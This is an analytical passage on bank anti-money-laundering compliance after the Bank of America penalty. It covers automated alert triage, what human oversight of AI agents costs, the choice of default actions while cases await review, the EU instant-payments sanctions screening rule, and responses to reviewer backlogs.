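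The Treasury said that activity had accumulated for long periods without investigation and that the late reports were of limited use to law enforcement, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026). Bank of America told AFP that it was committed to finishing the remaining work and that it files hundreds of thousands of suspicious activity reports a year, according to The Straits Times' *US fines Bank of America US$1.2b for anti-money laundering violations*.

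### Was automation or staffing to blame?

The regulators' findings only partly support Jones Walker's view that the Bank of America penalty is a warning against relying too much on automated monitoring. Event Processor applied fixed rules, and Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI. People chose the threshold, saw the test results and left the threshold unchanged for years. Legal 500 reports that managers focused on resources rather than fixing the system, and that a 2021 recalibration aimed at "case load reduction".

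Automation did contribute, because the bank's software automatically released a payment when its alert matched one that an analyst had earlier cleared as false. An analyst's single mistake could therefore become a permanent rule. An agent that decides new alerts by looking up past closures could repeat mistakes in the same way, especially if analysts rushed those closures to clear a backlog.

An earlier OCC case involved a system more like an agent that closes 8,000 of 10,000 alerts. The law firm Willkie (2026) reported on an order against a bank it calls CFSB, whose automated triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that needed further review. The OCC objected to the result. It is unclear from the published extract whether the system used a language model.

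Legal 500 says Bank of America probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, not hiring 750 more employees would have saved the bank $450 million over the six years before it lowered the threshold. The $1.2 billion penalty was more than twice that. Even so, a bank that saw more than about a 62% chance of escaping such a penalty would have expected to save money by understaffing, at the expense of the victims of the unreported crimes. This calculation excludes the cost of repairs and lost reputation.

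### What McKinsey says human oversight costs

In October 2026, McKinsey published figures on the cost of human oversight. The firm advises banks on adopting AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

When an agent performs a customer service task in banking, human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs and the language model for 20% to 25%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. The figures may differ for AML work, where a case can take hours. If they are roughly right, though, cheaper models won't save a bank much while people still check every output. Checking one output in ten would cut the variable running costs by about two-thirds, if oversight costs fell in proportion. McKinsey lists sampling among the ways to more than halve costs, but warns that in regulated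 work a bank must also consider compliance and risk.

McKinsey also reports that banks have cut the human time spent on monitoring investigations by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. With a 40% cut, each case in the backlog example would take 36 minutes, and ten analysts could clear 2,500 a month. Any saving above 25% would stop the backlog from growing. These estimates assume that analysts who work from an agent's file still recognise as many suspicious cases as before. McKinsey found that the agents' reports were more complete than the analysts' against a checklist, but this doesn't show that the conclusions were right.

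Checking agents for consistency could use up some of the savings. In the evaluations McKinsey cites, agents gave the same answer to the same input in 72% to 100% of runs. One bank had set its minimum at 70%. Suppose an agent runs twice on each of the 8,000 alerts it would close, and 25% of the second answers differ. If the bank escalates every disagreement, reviewers receive 2,000 more cases and their workload doubles. Some differences might concern only details, so the bank should escalate only when the recommendation changes.

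No independent measurement of these costs or savings seems to be public. A bank can measure them itself by giving a random half of its cases to analysts with the agent's file and the other half to analysts without it, then comparing the hours they spend and the suspicious cases they find. If it compares only the hours, it may mistake careless review for a saving.

### What the agent should do while a case waits

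The agent needs a default action while an escalated case waits for a person to read it. It can hold the case, let part of it go ahead under a lower limit, or refuse it, but each choice harms someone.

| Default | Loan application | Suspicious payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A good applicant may lose the car or flat the loan was for | An innocent customer can't pay rent, and a launderer may guess that the bank suspects him |
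| Proceed with a lower limit | The borrower may take on a debt that a reviewer would have refused | A launderer can still move money in small amounts |
| Refuse | A good applicant loses the loan | An innocent customer can't make the payment, and a launderer may use another bank |

Holding a case until someone can review it can do great harm when the queue is long, even though it seems cautious. During the pandemic, Bank of America's fraud filters wrongly blocked people from their unemployment benefits. Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million* reports that the bank had to return the money and compensate customers for the harm they suffered while their accounts were frozen. Hill's *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026) reports that the OCC ended its part of the case in June 2026.

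How long a hold remains sensible depends on what it prevents. Let p be the probability that a payment is criminal, L the loss that stopping it would avoid, d the harm to the customer for each day of delay, and w the expected wait in days. With a perfect reviewer, and ignoring the cost of the review, holding is better than releasing the payment when

d × w < p × L.

For a $2,000 payment with a 2% chance of being criminal, the expected loss (p × L) is $40. If each day's delay costs the customer $5, a hold is worthwhile for up to eight days. With a one-month backlog, a hold would cost the customer $150 to prevent an expected loss of $40. A bank should therefore consider the current queue length when choosing the default, and set that default in code so that the agent can't choose for itself. The calculation doesn't apply where the law forbids the payment, for example because the recipient is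 under sanctions.

A hold can also warn a suspect. The bank is not allowed to reveal that it has filed a SAR, but a customer whose transfers usually arrive within seconds will notice one that doesn't, and may empty his other accounts. A neutral message that the bank also uses for routine checks reveals less, but the customer is unlikely to believe that a routine check takes several weeks. An investigator may therefore prefer to let a small payment through and keep watching the account.

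A lower limit reduces both kinds of harm. The agent could release $500 of the $2,000 so the customer can buy food, or lend part of the sum an applicant needs. The code has to count these releases towards a cumulative cap, or a launderer could move a large sum in $500 parts. A partial loan works only if the smaller sum is useful and the borrower can afford to repay it.

Many alerts concern transfers that have already happened, so the bank can't hold them. If the agent leaves such an alert open, the account keeps working as before, so the default is in effect to let further transfers proceed. A bank with a long queue could have code lower the outgoing transfer limit on the riskiest of these accounts until someone has read the alert.

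### How the EU moved a check to keep payments fast

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant payments in euros to arrive within ten seconds at any time of day, which is too little time for a person to investigate a possible match with a sanctions list. Banks that screened every payment often had to reject legitimate ones because a customer's name resembled one on the list.

The regulation replaced checks on each instant payment with regular checks on customers. Banks must check their customers against the EU's lists of people and organisations whose assets are frozen. They must do this at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. They may not repeat the check on the payer and the payee while an instant payment is under way. Each bank checks its own customers, so both the payer and the payee are covered in a payment between EU banks.

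If a customer has the same name as someone on the sanctions list, an employee can compare their dates of birth once, with no payment waiting. Under the old method, the shared name could stop every payment the customer made. The solution works because whether someone is on a list doesn't depend on the payment. Suspicion of money laundering often depends on the payment's amount, its timing and the other party, so a bank can't settle it in advance. The regulation leaves AML monitoring and checks against other countries' sanctions lists in place.

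A lender can use the same idea for existing customers by having underwriters review the difficult files in quiet months and set each customer's credit limit in advance. The agent can then approve a $2,000 request at once if the amount is within the limit and code finds no important change, such as a new missed payment.

### More staff, a higher threshold, slower intake or a halt

Hiring more reviewers is the only response that changes neither the checks nor how customers are treated. In the backlog example, reviewing the 500 unreviewed cases would cost $25,000 a month. If reviewers catch every suspicious case and each missed case costs $5,000, this is worth the money when at least 5 of the 500 are suspicious. But recruiting and training reviewers takes time, and the backlog grows until they start.

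Raising the escalation threshold takes effect at once and is reasonable if fewer than 1% of the extra cases the agent would close are suspicious. The bank can test this first on a random sample of about 300. At the rates U.S. Bank found, 150 to 400 of the 500 cases would have led to a SAR. A bank should record the test, the number of missed cases it expects and the name of the person who accepted that risk. Legal 500 notes that Bank of America had no objective limit on missed cases for most of the period. A bank would repeat that fault if it counted its staff first and then set a limit merely to justify the caseload they can handle.

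A bank can't raise the threshold where the law requires a person to take part. From July 2027, an EU bank that receives more account applications than its staff can review will have to hire people or accept customers more slowly.

Slowing intake works better in lending than in AML monitoring. A lender can stop advertising, close a product to new applicants or tell people about the delay before they apply, so that they can go elsewhere instead of waiting a month for a decision. The lender loses revenue, which makes the shortage of reviewers visible to its managers. In AML monitoring, a bank can accept fewer new customers, but its existing customers' payments will continue to trigger alerts.

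An automatic halt is the fastest response, but the bank has to choose what to stop. If code suspended the agent when the queue became too long, all 10,000 monthly alerts would go to analysts who can clear 1,500, and the backlog would grow by 8,500 a month instead of 500. Suspending the agent is justified only if it is faulty. If there are too few reviewers, the code should stop whatever creates new cases or risk, such as accepting high-risk customers or raising transfer limits.

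The age of the oldest case should trigger warnings and limits on intake, because the average age can stay low while a few hundred difficult cases wait for months. A lender with 30 days to notify applicants of its decision might have code warn a manager when a complete application has waited 15 days, and stop taking new applications for that product at 22 days. The underwriters would then have about a week to decide the oldest cases on their merits.
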